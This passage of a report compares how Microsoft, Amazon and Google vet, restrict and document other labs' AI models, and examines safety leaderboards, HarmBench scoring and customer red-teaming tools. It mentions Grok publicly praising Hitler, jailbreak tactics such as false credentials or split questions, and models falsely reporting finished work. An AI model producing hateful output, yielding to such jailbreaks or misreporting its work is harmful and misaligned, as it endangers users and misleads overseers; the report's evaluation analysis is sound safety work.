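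Microsoft's earlier listings count against the suspicion that it was harder on Grok 4 because it owned a large part of OpenAI and had no known stake in xAI. It moved fast to list DeepSeek. It also moved fast to list Grok 3, even though Musk had already named Microsoft as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and Musk appeared during Nadella's conference speech. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, the situation changed because Grok publicly praised Hitler.

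That makes the delay look like a reasonable response to evidence, but it also suggests that how closely Microsoft examined the model depended on a scandal. The posts on X followed a change to one chatbot's instructions, which Azure customers would not necessarily have used. If the red-team reports were as bad as Warren's source thought, the underlying model had problems of its own, and Microsoft might have listed it in July without a careful review if the posts had not appeared that week. No one outside Microsoft can tell whether it would have delayed an OpenAI model with equally bad reports for three months.

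### Models that only approved customers can use

Some models stay restricted after the platform's review because they could do serious damage if misused. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model to secure their software. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws and showing how to exploit them, which helps both defenders trying to patch a system and attackers trying to break into it. Anthropic offered it to participants directly and through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry.

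Anthropic appears to have made most of the decisions about who got access. It ran the programme, and participants could use the model on any of the three platforms. Gerstenhaber (2026) described Google Cloud's private preview as part of Project Glasswing, open to a "select group" of customers. However, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presents prioritising companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software as a joint approach by Anthropic and AWS. It does not explain whether AWS could add or remove customers.

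Organisations that missed out may have heard nothing. AWS told customers that its account team would contact those on the list. There was no application page or waiting list in April, according to WaveSpeed (2026), a vendor's guide to getting access. A hospital that wanted to check its own software therefore had no application form and no refusal to appeal.

In June Anthropic released the next version in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to customers generally and had safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and replies. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without those classifiers. AWS made it available to a small group that already had Mythos Preview, so access in June depended on being on the April list (AWS, 2026). Anthropic kept the successor, Mythos 5.1, by invitation only, and as of September was offering it to a set of US organisations, according to the model directory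 LLM Reference.

OpenAI's restricted models became available on Bedrock on 11 August. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, and Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Amazon (2026) offered both to "eligible customers" and told them to contact OpenAI or their AWS account team about enrolment. In the announcement, Amazon left the details to OpenAI and did not define "eligible" or promise reasons to customers who are turned down.

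The two labs' models also have different data-sharing rules. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* requires customers to agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon says the Daybreak models require no data sharing with OpenAI and are designed so that nobody can read customers' requests or the models' replies. A lab that can inspect how customers use a dangerous model may discover that one of them should not have been given access. If nobody can inspect that use, preventing misuse depends more on choosing the right customers at the start, and Amazon has not published the criteria for that choice.

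AWS's own security teams were already using both Daybreak models when Amazon announced them. That is sensible, since flaws in AWS could affect a great many people. But AWS also sells security services, and a competing security company might have to ask an AWS account manager about access to the same models. AWS has little power to disadvantage that company if OpenAI makes every access decision, but if AWS has a say, the company has good reason to want the criteria in writing.

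### Where the platforms' safety frameworks stop

All three companies have published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework is written for models the company trains, so it leaves out most of the models sold on the company's marketplace.

Amazon commits not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" above certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Senior leaders review the evaluation results before launch, and Amazon publishes information about the evaluation with the model. That commitment does not cover Claude or GPT on Bedrock. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development acknowledges that Amazon both develops and deploys AI but concentrates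 on the Nova models.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with risks from "our models". When Google decides whether to release a risky model of its own, it may consider what rival models can already do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. If Google Cloud sold such a rival model, that model's availability would count in favour of releasing Gemini with weaker safeguards. Nothing suggests that Google has done this, but the framework does not rule it out.

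Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) "governs first party frontier model development" and covers another lab's model only when Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Microsoft then tests the model for signs of dangerous abilities. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Selling a model unchanged involves no retraining, so it never triggers the test.

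Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Microsoft's framework lists discovering new attacks that use such flaws as an example of high cyber risk. If Microsoft had trained the model, it would probably have had to reduce the risk to medium or low before deployment. It might have ended up with the same restricted release, since limiting access to trusted users is one of the framework's safeguards. Because Anthropic trained the model, the framework left Anthropic to judge whether the risk was low enough for release.

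This division makes sense because Anthropic has its own framework, and a second full assessment by each platform would repeat much of the work. But it leaves a gap when a lab has a weak framework or none. Microsoft has a broader AI governance programme with rules for models it deploys, and its tests of Grok 4 show that it can go well beyond a lab's own assurances. However, Microsoft has published the thresholds it applies to itself, but not the ones it used for Grok 4.

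### Records that would show a single standard

To check whether a platform followed its own listing criteria, an outsider would need those criteria in writing, dated before the decisions they govern, and the test results the platform had when it decided. Suppose a platform delays one lab's model because the model complies with 30% of harmful requests, and in the same month lists another lab's model that complies with 32% on the same test. Unless the platform can point to another difference, such as a stronger filter around the second model, it has applied two standards. If the second model complied with only 3%, the same delay would be evidence of a consistent rule. The public knows the approximate delays for Grok 4, R1 and OpenAI's models, but not the corresponding test results.

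A platform might take a long time to list a model because it is short of chips or still negotiating the price with the lab. An outsider would need to know when the platform received a copy it could test, when testing ended, and who approved the launch to distinguish these causes from safety concerns. For restricted models, the equivalent records are the eligibility rules, the number of customers who asked for access, and the reasons for any refusals, along with evidence of whether the platform's own teams met the same conditions as everyone else.

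The models a platform never listed are the hardest to study. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* points out that when Grok 4 became generally available on Foundry, Oracle also sold it but Bedrock did not. Amazon may have rejected it as unsafe, which would have been a warning to Microsoft's customers, but it may instead have failed to agree on terms with xAI or never had an offer.

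## What customers are told about a model's safety

When Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, its announcement did not explain what had worried its testers that summer. On the model's catalogue page, *Grok 4*, but not in the announcement, Microsoft writes that its evaluations found the model "less aligned than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct". Azure Direct is Microsoft's name for the models it sells under its own contract, and "aligned" here means roughly that a model keeps to its safety rules.

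### The system card, the catalogue page and the contract

One of the three main documents that customers can use to learn about a model's safety is the system card, which the lab writes and xAI calls a model card. According to xAI's summary in Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), xAI tested Grok 4.2 for malicious use and loss of control. The tests covered whether the model refuses harmful requests when a user tries to trick it, whether it will help with fraud, and whether it knows things that would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. xAI also measured honesty and sycophancy, which is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Customers have to look in xAI's own publications for the detailed results.

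The platform publishes the catalogue page, often using text from the lab. The page is mainly for developers who want to get the model running, so it covers what the model is good at, how much text it accepts and what it costs. Microsoft marks some of the gaps with the line "The provider has not supplied this information", which appears eight times on the Grok 4.2 page, including under the headings for the model's architecture and training time.

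The contract and accompanying documentation determine who is responsible for the model and what customers may do with it. Microsoft tells customers that, for every model in the catalogue, they are responsible for reading the catalogue description and the lab's model card, choosing a model that suits their purpose, and adding safeguards.

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants a public chatbot to answer questions about claims. It learns from the contract that checking the model is largely its own job. The catalogue page lists the price, and the system card may report how often testers succeeded in tricking the model. The insurer's developers need the technical details on the catalogue page to connect their software, but they may never look for the system card unless that page links to it.

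### What Microsoft means by "evaluated"

Microsoft publishes transparency notes that explain how its AI services work and where they fall short. In one note, as of April 2026, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models Azure sells directly, but that all other models "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Its examples include Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from the hosting company Fireworks AI.

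The arrangement behind that sentence changed two months later, when Microsoft announced on 29 June that Claude was generally available in Foundry, hosted on Azure. Claude stayed in the same category, although Microsoft might have taken responsibility for evaluating a model it ran on its own machines. As of 26 July, Microsoft's *claude-opus-5* offered a version hosted on Azure and still listed it among the partner models.

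The categories show customers whether anyone other than the lab has reviewed a model, but not whether the model is safe. Microsoft evaluated Grok 4, found it worse than others and sold it with a warning. A model that Microsoft has not evaluated may still be safe. Anthropic, for example, runs its own tests, and Microsoft's *Claude Opus 4.7* refers customers to a system card that describes them in detail.

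The two categories of model also affect how a customer should read a page with no warning. If the page is for one of OpenAI's models, Microsoft has evaluated the model and may have found nothing alarming or published its findings somewhere else. If the page is for Claude, Microsoft's position is that it has not evaluated the model. Customers who don't know about the categories will see no difference between these pages.

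Microsoft may leave it to the lab to provide evidence of a model's safety, even when Microsoft sells the model directly. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on Foundry in September 2026, Microsoft repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" and told customers that OpenAI planned to publish supporting evaluations. Microsoft added that Foundry's own controls "do not eliminate risk".

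Microsoft uses the term "Non-Microsoft Products" in two ways. In its transparency note, the term means the models Microsoft has not evaluated. In its catalogue overview, it means every model from another provider, which, read literally, includes Grok and GPT, even though Microsoft sells both directly and has evaluated them. A customer who finds the term in a contract therefore cannot tell from it whether Microsoft has tested the model.

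There is also some evidence that Microsoft has tested Claude. C# Corner, a website for software developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.47% on Microsoft's benchmarks, meaning that about 15 in every 1,000 harmful requests succeeded. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, Microsoft published a safety score for a model from a lab whose models it describes as unevaluated. Both statements could be true if "evaluated" refers to a full internal review and the score came from an automated benchmark. Microsoft does not explain in the note what an evaluation involves.

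Whichever category a model is in, Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety tests and offers a tool that sends hostile requests to the customer's application. The tool labels the replies for hateful, sexual or violent content, content about self-harm, and copyrighted text. It also tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The tool would suit the insurer's chatbot well because it tests the whole application, including any filters and instructions the insurer has added. But it works best in English, and it does not test whether a model deceives its users or could help someone plan a cyberattack. The insurer would still need the lab's system card for those risks.

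### Microsoft's warnings about Grok

Microsoft repeated its warning for later versions of Grok and strengthened it, changing "less aligned" to "less safe" in its *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*. The fullest version is in Microsoft's *grok-4.3*, which was still online on 21 September 2026. Microsoft found Grok 4.3 "less safe than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct" because it was more likely to produce harmful content, such as hateful or violent text or text glorifying self-harm, and because jailbreak attacks on it were more likely to succeed. Microsoft also refers customers to a chart that shows "significantly higher" jailbreak success rates for Grok 4.3 than for other models.

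Microsoft requires Grok 4.3's customers to use a system safety message, in which the developer tells the model what it must not do, and Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service. Microsoft warns that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and that the model may cause kinds of harm the filter does not cover. Customers should therefore test the model themselves before using it in a live product.

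Few sellers are this frank about something they sell. But on the main page, Microsoft does not say how much worse Grok 4.3 did than the other models, or name them. The comparison covers only models that Azure sells directly, so it leaves out Claude. It is useful to an insurer choosing between Grok 4.3 and a GPT model, but it does not show how Grok compares with Claude.

The warning for Grok 4.2, which xAI also writes as 4.20, is harder to interpret because it is about a different model. On the Grok 4.2 page, as of 1 June 2026, Microsoft reported that it had found *Grok 4.1* "less aligned" than other Azure Direct models, citing a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft had added a safety prompt to Grok 4.1 that customers could not disable, and told them they should also use their own safety messages and the content filter.

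It is unclear how much of this applies to Grok 4.2. Microsoft may have tested the new model and forgotten to update the name, or it may have carried over the finding from the old one. On the same page, xAI reports that Grok 4.2 is generally better than earlier versions at refusing harmful requests and at honesty. Grok 4.2 could have improved on 4.1 and still be less safe than the other models Microsoft sells. Other text on the page also seems to belong to another model. The page is for the reasoning version of Grok 4.2, but it includes a warning that the model may handle complex problems less well than "the reasoning variant".

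Customers could also easily miss the warning, which Microsoft put under "More information", after a line about distribution channels. The section headed "Safety evaluations" describes tests of deception, bias and dangerous knowledge, and reports that safeguards "reduced attack success rates significantly", but it gives no figures and refers readers to xAI for details. A customer who read only that section would have had a better impression of Grok than one who read the whole page.

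As of 29 August 2026, Microsoft's page *grok-4.6* gave customers no warning specific to Grok 4.6. It had no section on safety evaluations and no link to xAI's model card. It listed uses to avoid, such as making medical or legal decisions without human oversight, but that advice would apply to almost any language model. Microsoft may have added a safety section since then.

Grok 4.6's preview status at the time does not by itself explain the gap, because Grok 4.3 was also in preview in September and its page had the full warning. The gap also extended beyond xAI's models. As of 11 July, Microsoft's page for *gpt-5.6-sol* had no safety evaluation section or system card link, although the model was generally available and Microsoft sells it directly. The page does list "layered safeguards", including classifiers that detect misuse, among the model's capabilities.

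According to its documentation, Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly, so it should have had a result for Grok 4.6. But in late August, customers could not tell from the main page whether Grok 4.6 still had the problems Microsoft found in Grok 4.3, or had become worse.

### What Amazon publishes about other labs' models

Amazon also sells Grok 4.6. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) advises customers to review the "model card" before they start. xAI uses that term for a report that includes safety tests, but Amazon uses it for a page of technical documentation. As of 8 September, Amazon's page, *Grok 4.6*, lists the price per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), sample code, and the 34 regions where the model is available. It doesn't include safety results or known weaknesses, or link to xAI's own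 card, so a customer who followed Amazon's advice could wrongly believe they had read the model's safety information.

Amazon's nearest equivalent to a system card is the AI Service Card. AWS (2024) describes these cards as a single place to find an AI service's intended uses, its limitations and the choices Amazon made to design it responsibly, on subjects such as fairness, privacy and safety. Amazon writes them for "AWS AI services", and every card it announced in December 2024 covered one of its own models or tools. AWS's more recent card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, also covers an Amazon model, and AWS links to it from the model's page on Bedrock.

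AWS says that before it launched Nova Premier, another of Amazon's own models, its own experts and independent evaluators tested whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Amazon does not say on its Bedrock pages for Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 whether it ran similar tests on those models. Microsoft, by contrast, states that it did not evaluate Claude.

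Amazon is most likely to point customers to safety documents for OpenAI's models. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* refers customers to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub, where the lab publishes its safety reports. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Terra* has a link labelled "model/service card", the same label Amazon uses for Nova 2 Lite. Since Amazon writes service cards and OpenAI writes system cards, a customer cannot tell from the label who wrote the document.

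The licence links are just as unhelpful for working out who is responsible for a model. Amazon's page for its own model, Nova 2 Lite, links to the company's terms for third-party models, and AWS's *Claude Opus 5* links to the same terms.

Amazon describes one of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards in some detail because it can interrupt a customer's software. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model has classifiers that block some requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it refuses requests at "materially higher" rates than earlier Claude models. A refusal arrives with the code that normally means a request succeeded, so the customer's software has to check each reply for a separate refusal marker. It can then send the refused request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, sometimes at a discount. These details help developers keep an application running, but Amazon gives no figure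 for how often the classifiers miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one.

The platforms can give customers very different impressions of the same model. As of 7 November, AWS's *xAI* describes Grok 4.3 as having a "low hallucination rate", meaning it seldom makes things up, and as well suited to customer support and questions about financial documents. Microsoft's page for the same model carries the warning about harmful content and jailbreaks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can get its facts right and still be easy to jailbreak. But the insurer looking for a customer support chatbot would see a recommendation on Bedrock and a list of required safeguards on Foundry.

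### Current pages side by side

The table shows what the main catalogue pages contained on the dates given. All three labs have since released newer models. "Not checked" means the comparison does not cover that page or detail; the information may still be there. The comparison leaves out Google Cloud's pages and contract terms, Amazon's contract terms, and Microsoft's pages for its own models.

| Model and date in 2026 | Link to the lab's system card | Safety test results | Known weaknesses | Platform's own safety tests | Platform's stake in the lab | Date of last change |
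|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft Foundry** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 July | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5, 26 July | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Grok 4.6, 29 August | No | No | Only uses to avoid | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's own models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Own model | Not checked |
| **Amazon Bedrock** | | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, 10 September | Refers to OpenAI's safety hub | No | No | No | No | Launch date only |
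| Claude Fable 5.1, 11 November | No | No | More refusals | No | No | Launch date only |
| Grok 4.6, 8 September | No | No | No | No | No | Launch date only |
| Nova 2 Lite | Links to Amazon's service card | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Own model | Not checked |
| **Google Cloud** | | | | | | |
| All models | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

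None of the six pages for other labs' models gave a safety test result. On Foundry, a customer may still find one on a separate "Benchmarks" tab, where Microsoft shows scores for selected models. The table covers only each model's main page, so a "No" in the results column doesn't rule out a score on that tab.

Four of the six pages are for models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both labs. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft mentions these investments on the pages. Microsoft's quick facts for GPT-5.6 Sol list the model's provider as "Azure OpenAI", the name of Microsoft's own service. The investments are public, but a developer comparing models is unlikely to look for them in a quarterly report.

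Microsoft linked to Anthropic's system card on its catalogue page for Opus 4.7, and in its documentation it refers users of the restricted Mythos models to those models' system cards for guidance on responsible use. The catalogue page for Opus 5 had no such link, so a customer who upgraded from Opus 4.7 would have had to search for the new card, or might have kept relying on the old one.

The missing dates make changes like this hard to follow. The older Foundry page for Grok 4.2 was marked as last updated in May 2026, but the newer pages in the table have no such date. If Microsoft removed a warning because a new filter had fixed the problem, a first-time visitor would not know there had been a warning, and a customer who remembered it would not know when or why it was removed. A dated list of changes would give customers this information and take little work to keep.

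A page can also mislead customers even when it has every section they might want. Microsoft's *OpenAI gpt-5.1* (2025) has a section headed "Safety evaluations" with scores from OpenAI's jailbreak tests and a reference to a system card, so it would have earned a "Yes" in two columns of the table. But the scores are for GPT-4o (22 out of 100) and o1-preview (84), and the page gives none for GPT-5.1. Microsoft last updated the page in December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI released o1-preview. A hurried reader could easily mistake 84 for GPT-5.1's score.

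## How platforms test models and rank their safety

Microsoft publishes some safety scores on a leaderboard in Foundry that ranks models by how often they comply with harmful requests, but none of the six catalogue pages for other labs' models gave a score. Microsoft is therefore rating models from labs it partly owns and labs it competes with, while earning money from all of them on the same platform.

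The Financial Times revealed on 8 June 2025 that Microsoft would add safety to a leaderboard that already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said customers would be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models, according to Verdict (2025). PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety* noted that observers expected the leaderboard to influence which models customers bought. Microsoft launched the safety ranking on 20 June as a preview, which comes with advice not to rely on it for live products.

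### Which models get a score

Microsoft tests only some of the models in Foundry. According to its description of the method, it picks general-purpose text models and gives priority to those it sells under its own contract, because it considers them relevant to common uses of AI. The models it sells this way include OpenAI's models and Grok but not Claude.

This priority follows Microsoft's contracts more closely than its investments. The rule benefits OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake, but also xAI, in which Microsoft has no known stake. It does not benefit Anthropic, in which Microsoft has pledged to invest. The rule could still affect sales, because customers who sort the catalogue by safety will probably choose among the models that have scores.

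Some Claude models appear on the leaderboard. On 30 June 2026 they took two of the top five places for quality, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). It is less clear which of them have a safety ranking. Microsoft doesn't name the ranked models in its documentation, and its list of ways to compare Claude models in the catalogue includes capability, cost and speed but not safety. The second-hand safety score for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that at least that model is ranked.

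If a model has no benchmark results, Microsoft tells customers only that it has not published any yet. Microsoft may not have tested the model yet, or it may have tested it and withheld the result. For models with results, Microsoft adds the lab's own figures where available. Those figures may come from different requests or a more lenient judge, so customers need to check who ran each test before they compare two models.

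### How HarmBench produces the ranking

The safety ranking depends on HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. It covers cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment, copyright violations, other illegal activities and general harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* lists 400 requests, which Microsoft sorts into three groups: standard requests, contextual requests (which come with background text that makes them harmful) and requests for copyrighted material.

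Microsoft switches off its own content filters and sends each request to the model. HarmBench's evaluator, a program supplied with the test, then classifies the reply as harmful or not. The score is the attack success rate, so a model that gives 12 harmful replies to 400 requests scores 3%.

Microsoft asks the model for harmful content directly, without a cover story or any other attack strategy, so the word "attack" is misleading here. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to its requests, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, so Microsoft's version is much easier for a model to pass.

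Switching off the filters makes sense for comparing models, since a good filter could hide a bad model. But many Foundry customers leave the filters on, and the score does not measure how often a harmful reply would get through them. Microsoft could publish scores with and without the filters, which would also show customers how much protection they lose by turning the filters off.

The three groups then have to become one number. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft's launch announcement, writes that Microsoft aggregates the rates across the groups but gives no formula. The choice can change the order of the models. Imagine a test with 200 standard requests, 100 contextual ones and 100 about copyright:

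| Invented model | Standard failures | Contextual failures | Copyright failures | Rate over all 400 requests | Average of the three groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 20 | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| B | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Whether model A or model B ranks as safer depends on the method. Most of A's failures involve copying protected text, while B complies with eight times as many of the standard requests as A does. The insurer from the earlier examples would probably prefer A for a public chatbot, whatever the combined score. Microsoft publishes a separate ranking for each group, so a customer who looks beyond the main ranking can see this kind of difference.

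### Dangerous knowledge and hate speech

According to Verdict, Microsoft had planned to base the safety ranking on two other tests, WMDP and ToxiGen. At launch, it gave each test its own leaderboard instead.

| Test | What Microsoft measures | Safer result | Microsoft's filters | Counts towards the main safety ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Attack success rate | Lower | Off | Yes |
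| WMDP | Accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects | Lower | On | No |
| ToxiGen | F1 score for recognising hate speech | Higher | Off | No |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice exam on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly scores 0.70. Microsoft treats a higher score as worse because it indicates more knowledge that could help someone cause harm. But the exam doesn't test whether a model shares that knowledge, so a model with a high score may still refuse harmful requests. A weak model can also appear safe because it answers biology questions poorly.

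ToxiGen contains sentences about 13 minority groups, some subtly hateful and others harmless, and the model has to tell them apart. Say that 100 sentences are hateful and 100 are harmless, and the model flags 90, of which 80 really are hateful. Its precision is 80/90, or 0.89, meaning that 89% of what it flagged deserved flagging. Its recall is 80/100, or 0.80, because it caught 80% of the hateful sentences. The F1 score combines the two:

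F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84

A high score is useful to someone building a moderation system, but it doesn't show that the model itself avoids writing hate speech. Enkrypt AI's *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (2025) rightly made this objection, though the company sells safety testing and runs a rival leaderboard.

Enkrypt AI also argued, less convincingly, that results are not comparable when the filters are on for one test and off for the others. WMDP scores don't need to be comparable with HarmBench scores, as long as each test uses the same settings for every model. The filters also don't target the three subjects in WMDP, so they probably make little difference to its scores.

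### Reading the leaderboard

Customers can sort the full table by safety, open a bar chart of the ten best models, compare two or three models side by side, or plot safety against quality. The bar chart is the quickest to read, but a model with serious problems will not appear in it.

Microsoft's safety scores are easy to misread. Microsoft says in its method that a lower attack success rate is better, but in its leaderboard guide that a higher safety score is better. These statements would both be correct if Microsoft converts a 3% attack success rate into a safety score of 0.97. The guide calls the scores "normalized indexes", which suggests a conversion, but doesn't explain it. Someone who mistook a safety score of 0.97 for an attack success rate would reject one of the best-scoring models in the catalogue.

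### When a lead is too small to trust

Suppose two models each receive 200 harmful requests, and model A complies with 4 while model B complies with 8. Their attack success rates are 2% and 4%, so B looks twice as dangerous. But the 200 requests are only a sample of everything people might ask, and another 200 would give somewhat different results. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary from one sample to the next:

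√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 200 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The observed gap is 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.3 to 5.3 points (about two standard errors either way). The data are therefore compatible with B being much worse or slightly better. Each model would have to answer nearly 600 requests for a gap of this size to be two standard errors from zero.

This formula treats the two sets of requests as independent, although a leaderboard normally sends every model the same ones. Comparing the answers request by request can be more precise, but the result here would still be inconclusive. Even if B failed all four requests that A failed, plus four others, the models would differ on only those other four. If the models were equally safe, the same model would fail all four by chance one time in eight.

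If Microsoft used all 400 requests, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 1.47% means about six harmful replies. A competitor with ten would have a rate of 2.5% and rank lower, but the gap would be about one standard error. Microsoft describes no confidence intervals in its method. It could add them, or give the same rank to models it cannot tell apart.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs HELM Safety, a set of five safety tests that includes a version of HarmBench that uses direct requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reproduces the scores from November 2025, on a scale where 1 is safest.

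| Model | HarmBench | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. The result is also consistent with Microsoft's warning that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models it sold directly. Microsoft had a financial reason to prefer GPT-5, but Stanford ranked the models in the same order using its own grader.

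Most of the difference disappears in the averages because Grok 4 scored above 0.9 on the other four tests, which raised its average to 0.84. A platform could make all its models look respectable without falsifying any scores, by averaging a test on which their scores differ widely with several that nearly every model passes.

### What direct requests leave out

A model that refuses a plain request for a bomb recipe may provide one if the user claims to be a chemist, splits the question into harmless parts, or keeps asking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report for the network and security company Cisco, tested closed frontier models with single requests and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Cisco sells AI security, so it benefits when customers worry about jailbreaks, but the finding is a problem for any ranking based on single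 requests, because the top model may not be the one that best resists harmful requests in longer conversations.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, reports tests of how much it costs to break a model's safeguards against dangerous misuse. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and the weakest part of Grok's cost $24 to break. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried. An attacker with more money or a new idea might still succeed, but a bank or a hospital can learn more about the risk from determined attackers from the cost of breaking a model's safeguards than from its refusal rate.

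Microsoft's safety ranking also doesn't cover deception, such as a model reporting that it finished work it never did, or autonomous action, where a model with access to email or a payment system does something harmful while pursuing an ordinary goal. HarmBench is used to score what a model writes, but an AI agent can do damage without writing anything that looks harmful. The ranking also leaves out self-harm, although Microsoft's filters screen for it.

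*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared several labs' models and concluded that safety also depends on the language, the type of content and how the evaluators set up the test. A ranking based on text requests is therefore weak evidence for an insurer whose customers upload photos of their damaged cars.

Microsoft acknowledges many of these limits. It warns that no single public benchmark can represent the full safety of a system, and that scores may overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. It also mentions saturation, where so many models do well on a test that its scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks HarmBench as saturated. If that is right, the ranking will increasingly order the best models by differences too small to trust, and it will not measure the risks on which they still differ.

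### The tool customers run themselves

Microsoft's tool for customers to test their own applications is separate from the leaderboard. According to its transparency note, as of April 2026, it uses two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft has trained one of them further to write the attacks. The other rates the severity of any harmful content in the replies from "Very low" to "High" and gives a reason for each rating. The customer sets a threshold, and the defect rate is the share of replies rated at or above it. If the insurer sets the threshold at "Medium" and 15 of its 500 test replies are rated "Medium" or "High", its defect rate is 3%.

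OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Microsoft may have replaced it in the tool since April. The model's age probably matters more for the attacks than for the labels. An old model can still recognise a threat of violence, but it may be poor at devising attacks that work on a frontier model released two years later. In that case, the insurer would get a reassuring result because the attacks were weak.

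To check its automated judge, Microsoft had people and the judge rate the same material for each type of harm, including 500 English texts, on a scale from 0 to 7. It counted exact matches and ratings that differed by one or two levels. Agreement was high for sexual content and self-harm but lower for violence and hate, though the note gives no percentages. According to the note, the people and the judge were following guidelines that had come to differ, most of all for hate, so some of the disagreement may come from the instructions rather than from errors by the judge.

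Using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's competitors could bias the results. GPT-4o might be less likely to flag harmful replies that resemble its own. Suppose the insurer builds two versions of its chatbot, one on GPT and one on Claude, and human reviewers would find 50 harmful replies in every 1,000 from either. If the judge flags 45 of Claude's but only 35 of GPT's, the measured defect rates are 4.5% and 3.5%, and GPT wrongly appears safer. The bias could also work against GPT, for example if GPT-4o's attacks are especially effective on models related to it.

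Microsoft's published check could not detect either bias, because it measures the judge's agreement with people overall, not separately for each lab's models. Microsoft could fix this at little expense by having reviewers label a sample of replies without knowing which model produced them, then publishing how often the judge misses harmful replies from each lab. Customers can partly protect themselves by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another lab and reading the replies on which the two judges disagree.

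The leaderboard has less of this problem because Microsoft uses HarmBench's own evaluators there. In the original test, the evaluator is a classifier built on Meta's Llama 2, so neither Microsoft nor OpenAI supplied the underlying model.

### Evaluation tools at Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also sell evaluation services. By 2025, customers of Amazon's Bedrock could have one model grade another's replies for harmfulness, stereotyping and refusals, and could choose the judge from several labs' models. Google Cloud's service offered safety as one of its criteria and used Gemini as the default judge. Google's conflict of interest is more direct than Microsoft's in using GPT-4o, because Google owns Gemini outright, but this is not evidence that Gemini's judgements are biased.

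These services give private results to the customer who pays for the test and do not produce a public ranking like Microsoft's. An insurer that wants to compare GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 on Bedrock can run its own tests, which takes time and expertise, or look for an existing comparison by someone outside the platforms.

### What independent evaluators offer

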